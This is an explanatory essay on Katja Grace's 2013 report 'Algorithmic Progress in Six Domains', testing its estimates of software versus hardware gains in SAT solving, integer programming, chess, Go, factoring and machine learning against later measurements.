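# Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" (2013) and how its estimates held up

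## What the report asked and how it separated software gains from hardware gains

A computer can solve a problem faster if its hardware or its program improves. An algorithm is the step-by-step method a program follows to get from input to answer. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace gathered evidence on how fast algorithms had improved and how much they had contributed compared with better hardware. Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of AI more capable than people. MIRI (2013) released the report on 2 August 2013, and the final version is marked as last modified on 9 December 2013.

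Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of computation, or the same performance from less. OpenAI later applied the second sense to machine learning, where it means needing less computation to train a given capability. Hardware progress means getting more computation per second or per dollar from better machines. Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years, is a rough measure of it.

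The six areas are SAT solving (deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true), game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Operations research is the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Most of Grace's data there concern mixed integer programming (MIP), which means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, lists MIP itself as the area. The choice of areas had little theory behind it. In the LessWrong discussion thread *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one participant thought that Grace had mostly chosen areas where data were easiest to get, as a place to start.

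### The question behind it

MIRI wanted the data for a debate about the "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is a little above one, the reaction grows slowly, and if it is well above one, the pile explodes. Yudkowsky also asked whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky", because smooth growth would make a slowly improving system less worrying.

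Past software progress offers some evidence about how an intelligence explosion would unfold, but it can't settle the question. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. A small group that happened to make a large jump could pull far ahead, which would be harder if progress were steady. Grace also cautioned against applying past rates directly, because AI systems more able than human researchers might work faster and the economic value of mature AI would attract more money. The ideal data would show how much improvement a year of a skilled person's work produces, but nobody records such inputs well, so Grace mostly collected data on outputs.

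The report did not forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know the date, but that strong information about it seemed out of reach. Hans Moravec had estimated in 1988 how much computing power would match the brain's. Computers that powerful existed by 2008, earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

### Taking the hardware out

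The cleaner way to isolate software gains is to run old and new programs on the same problems and the same machine, then compare the times. The organisers of the SAT competitions, for instance, used identical processors in 2007 and 2009. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes such a test on 1,852 practical MIP problems, using versions of one commercial solver from 1991 to 2007. The method needs old programs that still run, and the result depends on the problems chosen, since an old program may perform at its worst on a large modern problem. Grace proposed rerunning historical algorithms on modern machines as future work for many of the areas.

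Elsewhere Grace estimated how much of the total progress came from hardware and attributed the rest to software. Speed-ups multiply, so for speed this means dividing the total gain by the hardware gain. If a task runs 1,000 times faster and the machines are 30 times faster, software accounts for a factor of about 33. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. The hardware's share of a rating gain is estimated by multiplying the points added by each doubling of computing speed by the number of doublings, and the remaining points are attributed to software. The weakness of this method is that overestimating the hardware's contribution leads to underestimating the software's, and vice versa.

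Rates in different areas need a common unit, and the halving time provides one. It is the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. Suppose solving time on a fixed machine falls by a fraction r each year. After t years a fraction (1 − r)^t of the original time remains, and setting that equal to one half gives

halving time in years = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − r)).

A 50% annual cut means a halving time of 12 months. A 29% cut means about 24 months, the pace of Moore's law, so software with that rate of cuts improves as fast as hardware. A 10% cut means about six and a half years.

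### Speeding up or slowing down

Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on how it is measured. Grace gives the example of a chess program that gets faster. Each doubling of speed doubles the number of positions the program can examine, so a series of doublings produces an exponential curve. Search depth, the number of levels the program looks ahead in the tree of possible moves, rises steadily and far more slowly, because each further level multiplies the positions to examine. By one estimate Grace cites, searching one level deeper requires six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings. The Elo rating also rises steadily, by a roughly constant number of points per doubling, at least over part of the range.

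Percentage scores can mislead in a similar way. Going from 90% to 91% accuracy removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while going from 30% to 31% removes one in seventy. Grace thought the first step arguably made translation software much more useful than the second did, though they look equal on a chart of percentages. Grace suggested measuring output on the same scale as input when predicting whether self-improvement would lead to further self-improvement.

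The main finding was that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, and that most were incremental, forming fairly smooth curves over periods of years. Moore's law gives five doublings in a decade, a factor of 32. Software improving at 50 to 100% of that pace would add 2.5 to 5 doublings, a further factor of about 6 to 32.

That range is a judgement based on mixed evidence, and some areas fall outside it. Grace could not separate the two sources of progress in factoring, and most of the machine-learning data were accuracy scores. Grace's round figure for SAT solvers, about 10% less time per year, is about 30% of the pace of Moore's law by the formula above. The MIP solvers doubled in speed every year, about twice the pace of Moore's law. The "50 to 100%" range is based on chess, Go and physics simulation, where the split between software and hardware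 gains depends either on subtraction or on a chart that other people drew.

### Which algorithms get noticed

People write about algorithms that improve quickly, so a survey of published examples will tend to overstate the usual rate of progress. Grace warned of this selection effect near the start of the report, and advised readers to consider authors' motives, to trust contests planned in advance over surveys made afterwards, and to treat many of the estimates as optimistic. Benchmarks add another bias, because developers work on what they can score, and it is easier to score speech recognition in one setting than across the range of settings in which it works. Grace still saw some use in an optimistic sample for showing the high end of progress.

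Grace's physics-simulation data come from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. Keyes, in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, traces the report to a June 2003 workshop where the office asked more than 300 computational scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times their present computing power. Jardin, in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, says the office was already funding the attendees. The chart that Grace reproduced tracks the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations and shows software gains about as large as the hardware gains. Grace noted that the chart came with little explanation and that its authors had probably picked examples that showed progress.

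Software has a much bigger share of the gains in another passage of the same document, which covers model spin systems, simplified models of magnetism. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have sped up these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms added seven more. The algorithms halved the running time about every 13 months, while the computers doubled in speed about every 30 months. The document therefore includes one case where hardware and software contributed about equally and another where software contributed more than twice as many orders of magnitude. It was written to win support for simulation, and these two cases don't show how a typical simulation fared.

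Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin, supplied a more famous case, a production-planning problem in linear programming (MIP without the whole-number requirement). Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and software of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed this 43-million-fold improvement to processors that were about 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were about 43,000 times faster. Grace included the problem but commented that it was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

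The factor of 43,000 appears to come from a test Bixby reports, in which different versions of the CPLEX solver ran on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The test problem was a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speed-up of 43,500 times from 1988 to 2003. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives almost exactly 82 years, so the 82-year figure for 1988 is most likely a calculation rather than a recorded time.

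Grötschel's measurement is good evidence about one model but much weaker evidence about linear programming in general. Grace also quotes an earlier figure from Bixby for a whole class of linear programs, which credits algorithms with a speedup factor of 3,300 and machines with 1,600 in the years before 2004, and finds little algorithmic gain afterwards. Counted in doublings, software contributed about 1.5 times as much as hardware on Grötschel's problem and about 1.1 times as much on the wider class.

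In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that this claim was based on data from a single example, linear programming solvers. They built a much broader sample from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. It contains 113 families of algorithms, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. They included a family if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss.

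Sherry and Thompson did not time programs. They counted an improvement whenever someone found an algorithm with a better worst-case growth rate, meaning that the number of steps rises more slowly as the input gets larger. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n saves a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand and about 50,000 when n is a million. They then compared yearly improvement with a standard benchmark of processor speed. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a method whose cost grew exponentially gave way to one whose cost did not. The rest depended heavily on the size of the problem:

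| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | about 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | about 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | about 2.8 years |

At all three sizes, the median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware. This is good reason to doubt that "50 to 100%" describes algorithms in general, though some of the families that didn't improve may already have an optimal algorithm.

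Sherry and Thompson's study does not directly test Grace's numbers, however. It covers only problems with exact, provably correct answers, and excludes measures such as chess ratings. It also misses improvements that don't change how fast an algorithm's running time grows with problem size. For example, according to Bixby's slides, the test that found a 43,500-fold gain used the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Better implementation of that method made the planning problem tractable, but Sherry and Thompson's method would not count this as progress.

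The same difference could explain why Sherry and Thompson found "large, but infrequent improvements" in algorithms, in contrast to the steady advance of hardware, while Grace found mostly incremental gains. A theoretical discovery arrives all at once, but a working solver or chess program can also improve through many small refinements between discoveries. Finished programs are probably the closer analogy for Yudkowsky's question, since an AI improving itself would gain from both refinements and discoveries. But Grace's curves come from areas where people were already tuning programs against a score, and one would expect progress to look smoothest there.

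## The measurements in SAT solving, integer programming, chess, Go and factoring

### SAT solving

Programmers have tuned SAT solvers for a regular public competition since 2002, and the organisers publish how long each solver takes on each problem. Grace used 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. Most problems changed between contests, but 189 industrial and handcrafted ones appeared in two consecutive contests and were solved both times. For each of these, Grace divided the fastest time in the later contest by the fastest time in the earlier one.

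The average ratio was 0.65, a 35% drop in time over two years, or 19% per year. Some problems took almost no time in the second contest, others took as long as before, and a few took two to ten times longer.

Averaging ratios gives every problem equal weight. The original times ranged over six orders of magnitude, so comparing total times would have mostly reflected the hardest problems. Grace noted that equal weighting also introduces a bias, because solvers sometimes finish quickly by luck, and a lucky time in the first contest makes the second time look slow. The true rate of progress is therefore probably somewhat higher than the average suggests.

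The contests also include random problems, which the organisers generate anew for each contest from the same distributions. About half are solvable, and solvable and unsolvable problems take very different amounts of time, so the median time varies erratically. Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles instead.

| Yearly cut in solving time | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
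| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

The faster progress after 2009 coincides with a change of machines. The 2011 machines had newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed, but four times the cache and 16 times the memory. Grace doubted that the new hardware could explain the whole difference, but only the 2007–2009 column measures software alone.

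Solvers improved more on harder industrial and handcrafted problems. By this measure, they got 9% faster per year on problems that first took under a second and 24% faster per year on those that first took over 100 seconds. An average over SAT problems therefore depends on how many hard ones it includes.

Grace estimates progress at 5–15% per year in the summary and rounds this to about 10% in the conclusion. Six of the nine figures in the table are higher than 15%, so the summary estimate seems too low for the data, even before correcting for the bias towards slow progress.

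Grace recommended running historical programs on modern machines. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this and also ran modern programs on a historical machine. One team consisted of three solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a 2019 computer. The other consisted of three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved for both teams, as well as for the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

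| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. But the teams tied, at 124, on the number of problems that at least one member solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

A percentage split between hardware and software can also mislead, because it depends on which changes first. From an average of 53 problems, new hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but the two together add 138. Software therefore gets credit for 80% of the total gain if the hardware changes first and 30% if the software does.

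The result also depends on which old solvers were chosen. All three already used conflict learning, the big advance of the period, in which a solver records why an attempt failed so that it can avoid the same dead end later. Satz, a 1998 solver without conflict learning, solved only 9 of the 200 problems on the 2019 computer. If the old solvers had all been like Satz, software would have looked far more important.

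### Mixed integer programming

Grace's estimate that MIP solvers doubled in speed every year comes from Bixby's test of successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 problems. Grace inferred that the hardware was fixed, and *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) confirms this. But it also cites a comparison by the optimisation researcher Andrea Lodi, in which the 2007 version of CPLEX was on average (geometric mean) only 67.9 times as fast as the 1991 version. Doubling every year would have made it 65,536 times as fast over those 16 years.

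The time limit probably explains much of this gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, while the 2007 version solved 67%. A direct comparison can't measure how much longer the 1991 version would have needed for the problems it didn't finish, so Lodi's 67.9-fold figure is a low estimate. It corresponds to a halving time of about 2.6 years. The yearly doubling comes from Bixby's chart, which shows the speed-up from each version to the next. Multiplying those speed-ups together gives a much larger total.

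Later estimates that use Bixby's method stay close to the original trend. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a 780,000-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains, or one doubling every 15 months. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that the person who designed the benchmark and did the analysis ran Gurobi, a company that sells a solver.

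For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest commercial solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020, so that the results didn't depend on a single company's product. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a recent desktop processor. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, and algorithms had improved by a factor of about 50 for MIP and about nine for linear programming. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed 1.3 times as much as hardware in MIP and about 0.7 times as much in linear programming.

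Individual speedups varied enormously around the averages. With hardware and software combined, one problem went from 54 seconds to 1.6, while another went from 32 hours to under three seconds. Koch and colleagues consider their factor of 50 a considerable underestimate, because it leaves out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. They list 149 benchmark problems that no old solver finished within 24 hours but at least one new solver did. The factor is also biased upward in one respect, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once while the old MIP codes used one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain depends on hardware that the old programs couldn't exploit.

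### Chess

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. To work out how much of this came from hardware, Grace needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed, but estimates of this varied widely.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of the chess program BELLE against each other at different search depths. Each extra level added about 200 points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Each level takes 2.6 doublings of computation, so this comes to about 77 points per doubling. Data from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess programs, give a much lower figure. In 2008 the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After allowing for the cores and the operating system, Grace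 attributed 0 to 30 of those points to the doubled speed. Chess forums usually quote 60 points per doubling.

If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, there are between 0.5 and 0.67 doublings in a year. Multiplying by the points per doubling and dividing by 50 gives hardware's share:

| Source | Elo points per doubling | Points per year from hardware | Hardware's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
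| Change of machines in 2008 | 0–30 | 0–20 | 0–40% |
| Chess forums | 60 | 30–40 | 60–80% |
| Thompson's experiments | about 77 | 39–52 | 77–100% |

Grace's statement that hardware accounts for "approximately half" of the progress is therefore in the middle of a range from none to all of it. Programs also improved when compared on equal hardware, so hardware can't account for all of the progress, at least in recent years. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. The best program on the same list in 2013 was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. Almost all of this gain came in one jump around 2008, so it is a poor guide to the long-run rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the 2008 jump in the Swedish ratings was equal to four years of ordinary progress and attributes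 part of it to the new machines.

The sources may have disagreed because doubling a program's computation adds many more Elo points on a slow computer than on a fast one. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), the LessWrong user Hippke repeatedly halved the computation that the 2016 program Stockfish 8 could use per move. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the twelfth by 335. Thompson's machines were slow and the Swedish association's 2008 machines were fast, so both of their figures could be right for their time. Subtracting a constant number of points per doubling to account for four decades of hardware improvements therefore can't give a reliable answer.

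Hippke was responding to a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Christiano wanted to separate software that is better on any machine from software that is better mainly because it was designed for bigger machines. He proposed measuring how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one on the old program's hardware, and how much an old program needs to match a new one on modern hardware. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this test. In the SAT experiment, a likely example of such adaptation is MapleSat19, the 2019 champion, which solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of its team on the old one.

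In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke played Rebel 6, a program from the era of 90 MHz Pentium computers, against a modern Stockfish on the same modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, and the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, processors under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish.

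Hippke credited algorithms with 50–70% of the progress. Faster hardware gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points, and Hippke divided this by the gap between the two versions to get hardware's share. The gap was 379 or 631 points, depending on the rating list. But it seems to have been measured on equal hardware. If so, the gain from faster processors should be added to the gap, which raises software's share to about two thirds to three quarters. Measured in doublings, software gained five and hardware gained three.

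Even so, this is only the second half of Christiano's test, so the five doublings include adaptation to bigger computers. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, and a comparison of playing time leaves out the computation used to train it.

### Go

Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs for an even game. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early evidence is patchy. In an annual challenge against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change over another three years. Ratings from an online Go server, which players in the field trusted more, also showed about one stone a year between 2007 and 2013.

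Doubling a Go program's computation added roughly 100 Elo points at middling levels of play, enough to beat the original about 65% of the time, and less at higher levels. Grace judged these gains consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. At 0.5 to 0.67 doublings a year, that share requires a stone to be worth about 100 to 130 Elo points. The hardware used in the online games was also unknown, and programmers tended to bring better machines to important contests.

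In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one without a handicap. DeepMind had already reported that AlphaGo won most of its games against the strongest commercial programs even when it gave them four stones. At Grace's rate, four stones is four years of progress, and it came from a single new system. AlphaGo broke the pattern Grace had described, in which Go programs improved fairly consistently on a scale of a few years.

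It is harder to say how much of the jump was algorithmic. AlphaGo combined an existing method of searching possible moves with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's question argued that new hardware had made such networks practical, and that the underlying algorithms were fairly old. The same participant gave the example of KataGo, a later open-source program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while doing almost no search. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. Measured by computation during play, this is a very large algorithmic gain, but KataGo did most of its computing beforehand, in training, which Grace's method for Go doesn't count.

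### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on this being hard for large numbers. Grace reported that the record for the largest number factored had grown by 5.5 digits per year, while the computing time used to set each record rose about ten-thousand-fold. Because computing time was not limited, the records don't show how much of the growth came from better methods and how much from more computing.

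AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, revised the rate to about 4.5 digits per year in its 2017 *Progress in general purpose factoring*. The new rate is lower mostly because of the choice of dates. The record rose from about 20 digits in 1970 to 232 in 2009, or 5.4 digits per year, but the same gain spread over the years to 2017 is 4.5 per year. Between 1988 and 2009 the rate was about six. AI Impacts also estimated that computing power per dollar rose about 100,000-fold between 1990 and 2010, so the records roughly show what a fixed budget could achieve.

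The growth in the factoring record can be roughly divided between more computing and better methods if one knows how fast the computing required rises with the number of digits. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers behind the 250-digit record, told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that 260 digits should take about three times as much computing as 250. At that rate, ten thousand times more computing adds about 84 digits, while the record grew by 116 between 1990 and 2009. At smaller sizes, ten more digits more than triple the computing required, so 84 is probably too high. On this estimate, better methods supplied at least a quarter of the extra digits.

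Progress then slowed sharply. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, the 232-digit record set in December 2009 stood for ten years, until a different team with some of the same members reached 240 digits in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. The next record, at 260 digits, came in September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 16 days later an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits. That is still the record. Since 2009, the record has grown by an average of about 2.3 digits per year, less than half of Grace's rate.

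*Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the 2026 records to a graphics-processor version of the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, and describes this as faster engineering with no mathematical break. The case fits awkwardly into Grace's two categories because it required better software, but that software helped by giving access to faster hardware.

### Testing the headline

Grace's round figures for the two areas with the cleanest measurements both fall outside the headline range of 50–100%, with SAT solving below it and mixed integer programming (MIP) above it. Only chess, Go and the physics chart are left to support the range, and the chess evidence was consistent with almost any answer.

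The range looks more accurate when compared with the underlying data and the later reruns. The table compares each with hardware that doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months.

| Measurement | Halving time | Pace relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, Grace's round figure | 6.6 years | 23–30% |
| SAT, the 189 repeated problems | 3.2 years | 47–62% |
| MIP, Grace's yearly doubling | 1 year | 150–200% |
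| MIP, CPLEX 1991 and 2007 compared directly | 2.6 years | 57–76% |
| MIP, best solvers of about 2001 and 2020 | 3.4 years | 45–59% |
| Chess, Stockfish 2013 and 2021 | 1.6 years | 94–125% |

Every estimate except Grace's two round figures overlaps with the 50–100% range. The estimates from the two direct MIP comparisons are probably too low because the old solvers failed on so many problems. The SAT figure includes the effect of the change of machines in 2011.

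The comparison also depends on what counts as hardware progress. Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold hardware gain over about 19 years, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given more than 700-fold. MIP algorithms improved about half as fast as hardware would have under Moore's law, but faster than the speed-up that solvers actually got from new processors.

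## Machine learning, from accuracy scores to training compute

Machine learning was the hardest area to fit into Grace's comparison, because accuracy scores can't be divided by a hardware gain. Later researchers instead estimated how much training computation a program needs to reach a fixed score. Most of their estimates of algorithmic progress are well above Grace's range, and since 2025 there has been a dispute about what they measure.

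### What the scores showed

The longest series is for parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Reported accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93.2% by 2008. The error rate fell by more than half in the first three years and by about a third in the next sixteen, so progress slowed on that measure too. However, the figures come from different tests, and the textbook that supplied the later ones warned that they were not directly comparable.

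The other series are shorter. Most groups that entered a US government evaluation of machine translation in both 2008 and 2009 scored better in 2009. In the PASCAL contests, where programs had to recognise and locate objects in photographs, progress at locating objects was slow in 2011 and some scores fell. Roger Moore, a speech-recognition researcher, thought error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%.

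The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a general pattern in which an almost trivial method often does fairly well. For example, a program that links each pronoun to the most recent noun that fits will be right 75–80% of the time. A moderate amount of work then brings a clear improvement, and a lot of data and tuning brings a little more. After that, Davis thought, returns diminish steadily, and software for language and vision tends to stop improving well below human ability.

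Grace summarized the results as "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", which was a fair reading of these scores. But the report also contained a warning against extrapolating them. In a 2013 email, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, described the October 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%.

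LeCun's explanation shows why such scores couldn't be compared with hardware. The winning method was a convolutional network, an established technique, with a few new tricks. LeCun credited the result to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which let the team train a network in about a week on one machine, together with a large dataset and eight months of experiments. The ten-point gain therefore came from hardware, software and data, and the score can't be used to work out how much each contributed. For chess, there were rough estimates of how many rating points a doubling of speed was worth. Grace found a similar relationship only for data, in studies where speech-recognition errors fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor.

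The plateaus did not last. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers and far below Moore's floor. Programs reached human-level performance on ImageNet within seven years, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* notes that they reached it on GLUE, a later set of language tests, in nine months.

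### Counting the compute behind a fixed score

That paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, was the first well-known attempt to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They measured how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team had won in 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of training images, and the number of passes through those images needed to reach that accuracy.

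By 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, equivalent to halving every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

The factor of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step of training, often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The method also does not measure abilities that no earlier network had, and Hernandez and Brown thought that these were probably a larger part of progress than efficiency.

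Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference year. Between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew about 7.5-million-fold.

### Epoch's estimates

Hernandez and Brown compared networks at one level of accuracy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, instead fitted a formula to published results at many levels. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used about a hundred models tested on ImageNet. Their formula gives each model a compute score:

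C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(training compute)

A second score does the same for the number of training images. The formula converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two to predict the model's accuracy, so a model short of either compute or data does badly. Fitting the formula to the real accuracies gives the coefficients, where b is how much a year of better algorithms adds to the score and c is how much extra compute adds.

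The halving time follows from keeping C constant. Halving the training compute lowers C by c × ln 2, while each passing year raises it by b. Better algorithms therefore make up for the lost compute in

T = ln 2 × c / b years.

This is also how long algorithms take to double effective compute. The fitted values b = 0.159 and c = 0.154 give about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

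Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each predicts the next word of a text. They estimated separate doubling times for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and for training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so their growth rates add:

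1/T = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(text)

If each doubled in effect every 16 months, for instance, effective compute would double every eight months. The median estimate of the doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Both results are much faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. An old algorithm can reach a low target with a little more compute, so a new one doesn't save much, but it might need an enormous amount to match the best recent models. In their model the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 6.7 months at 80% and less than one month at 88%. (These accuracies count only the network's first guess, and AlexNet gets about 63%.)

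But the easy target can't be the main reason for the gap. Even at AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a halving time of less than eight months, compared with the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured. Sixteen months is still within Epoch's wide interval for vision, though.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered their result consistent with earlier work, including Grace's, in which hardware and software contributed about equally. Epoch AI summarises the split for image recognition as roughly 45% of progress from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. The SAT experiment showed that such a split depends on which factor changes first, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every possible order.

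But training compute grew partly because developers spent more money on machines, whereas Grace compared algorithms with hardware progress alone. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, a nine-month halving time means that algorithms improved at 200–270% of hardware's pace, far above Grace's 50–100%. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time gives 110–150%. Algorithms' share of progress in machine learning was as low as about half only because training compute was also growing much faster than Moore's law.

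### How much depends on scale

Epoch's formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues warned that this assumption might be wrong. Extrapolating their rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

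They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and was standard before 2017. They tested both at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the models of 2023 gives a gain of about 350-fold from switching to the Transformer.

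The other change that matters more at large scale is how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Advice from 2020 favoured making models bigger. In 2022 the researchers behind the Chinchilla model showed that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction improves efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. Combining it with the gain from the Transformer and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold per year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

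For very small models, the total could be only about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Moore's law gives 32-fold in a decade, or 5 doublings, so the ratio would fit Grace's range.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how this can mislead. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger models, Epoch's method would have recorded a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, even though nobody had improved the algorithm.

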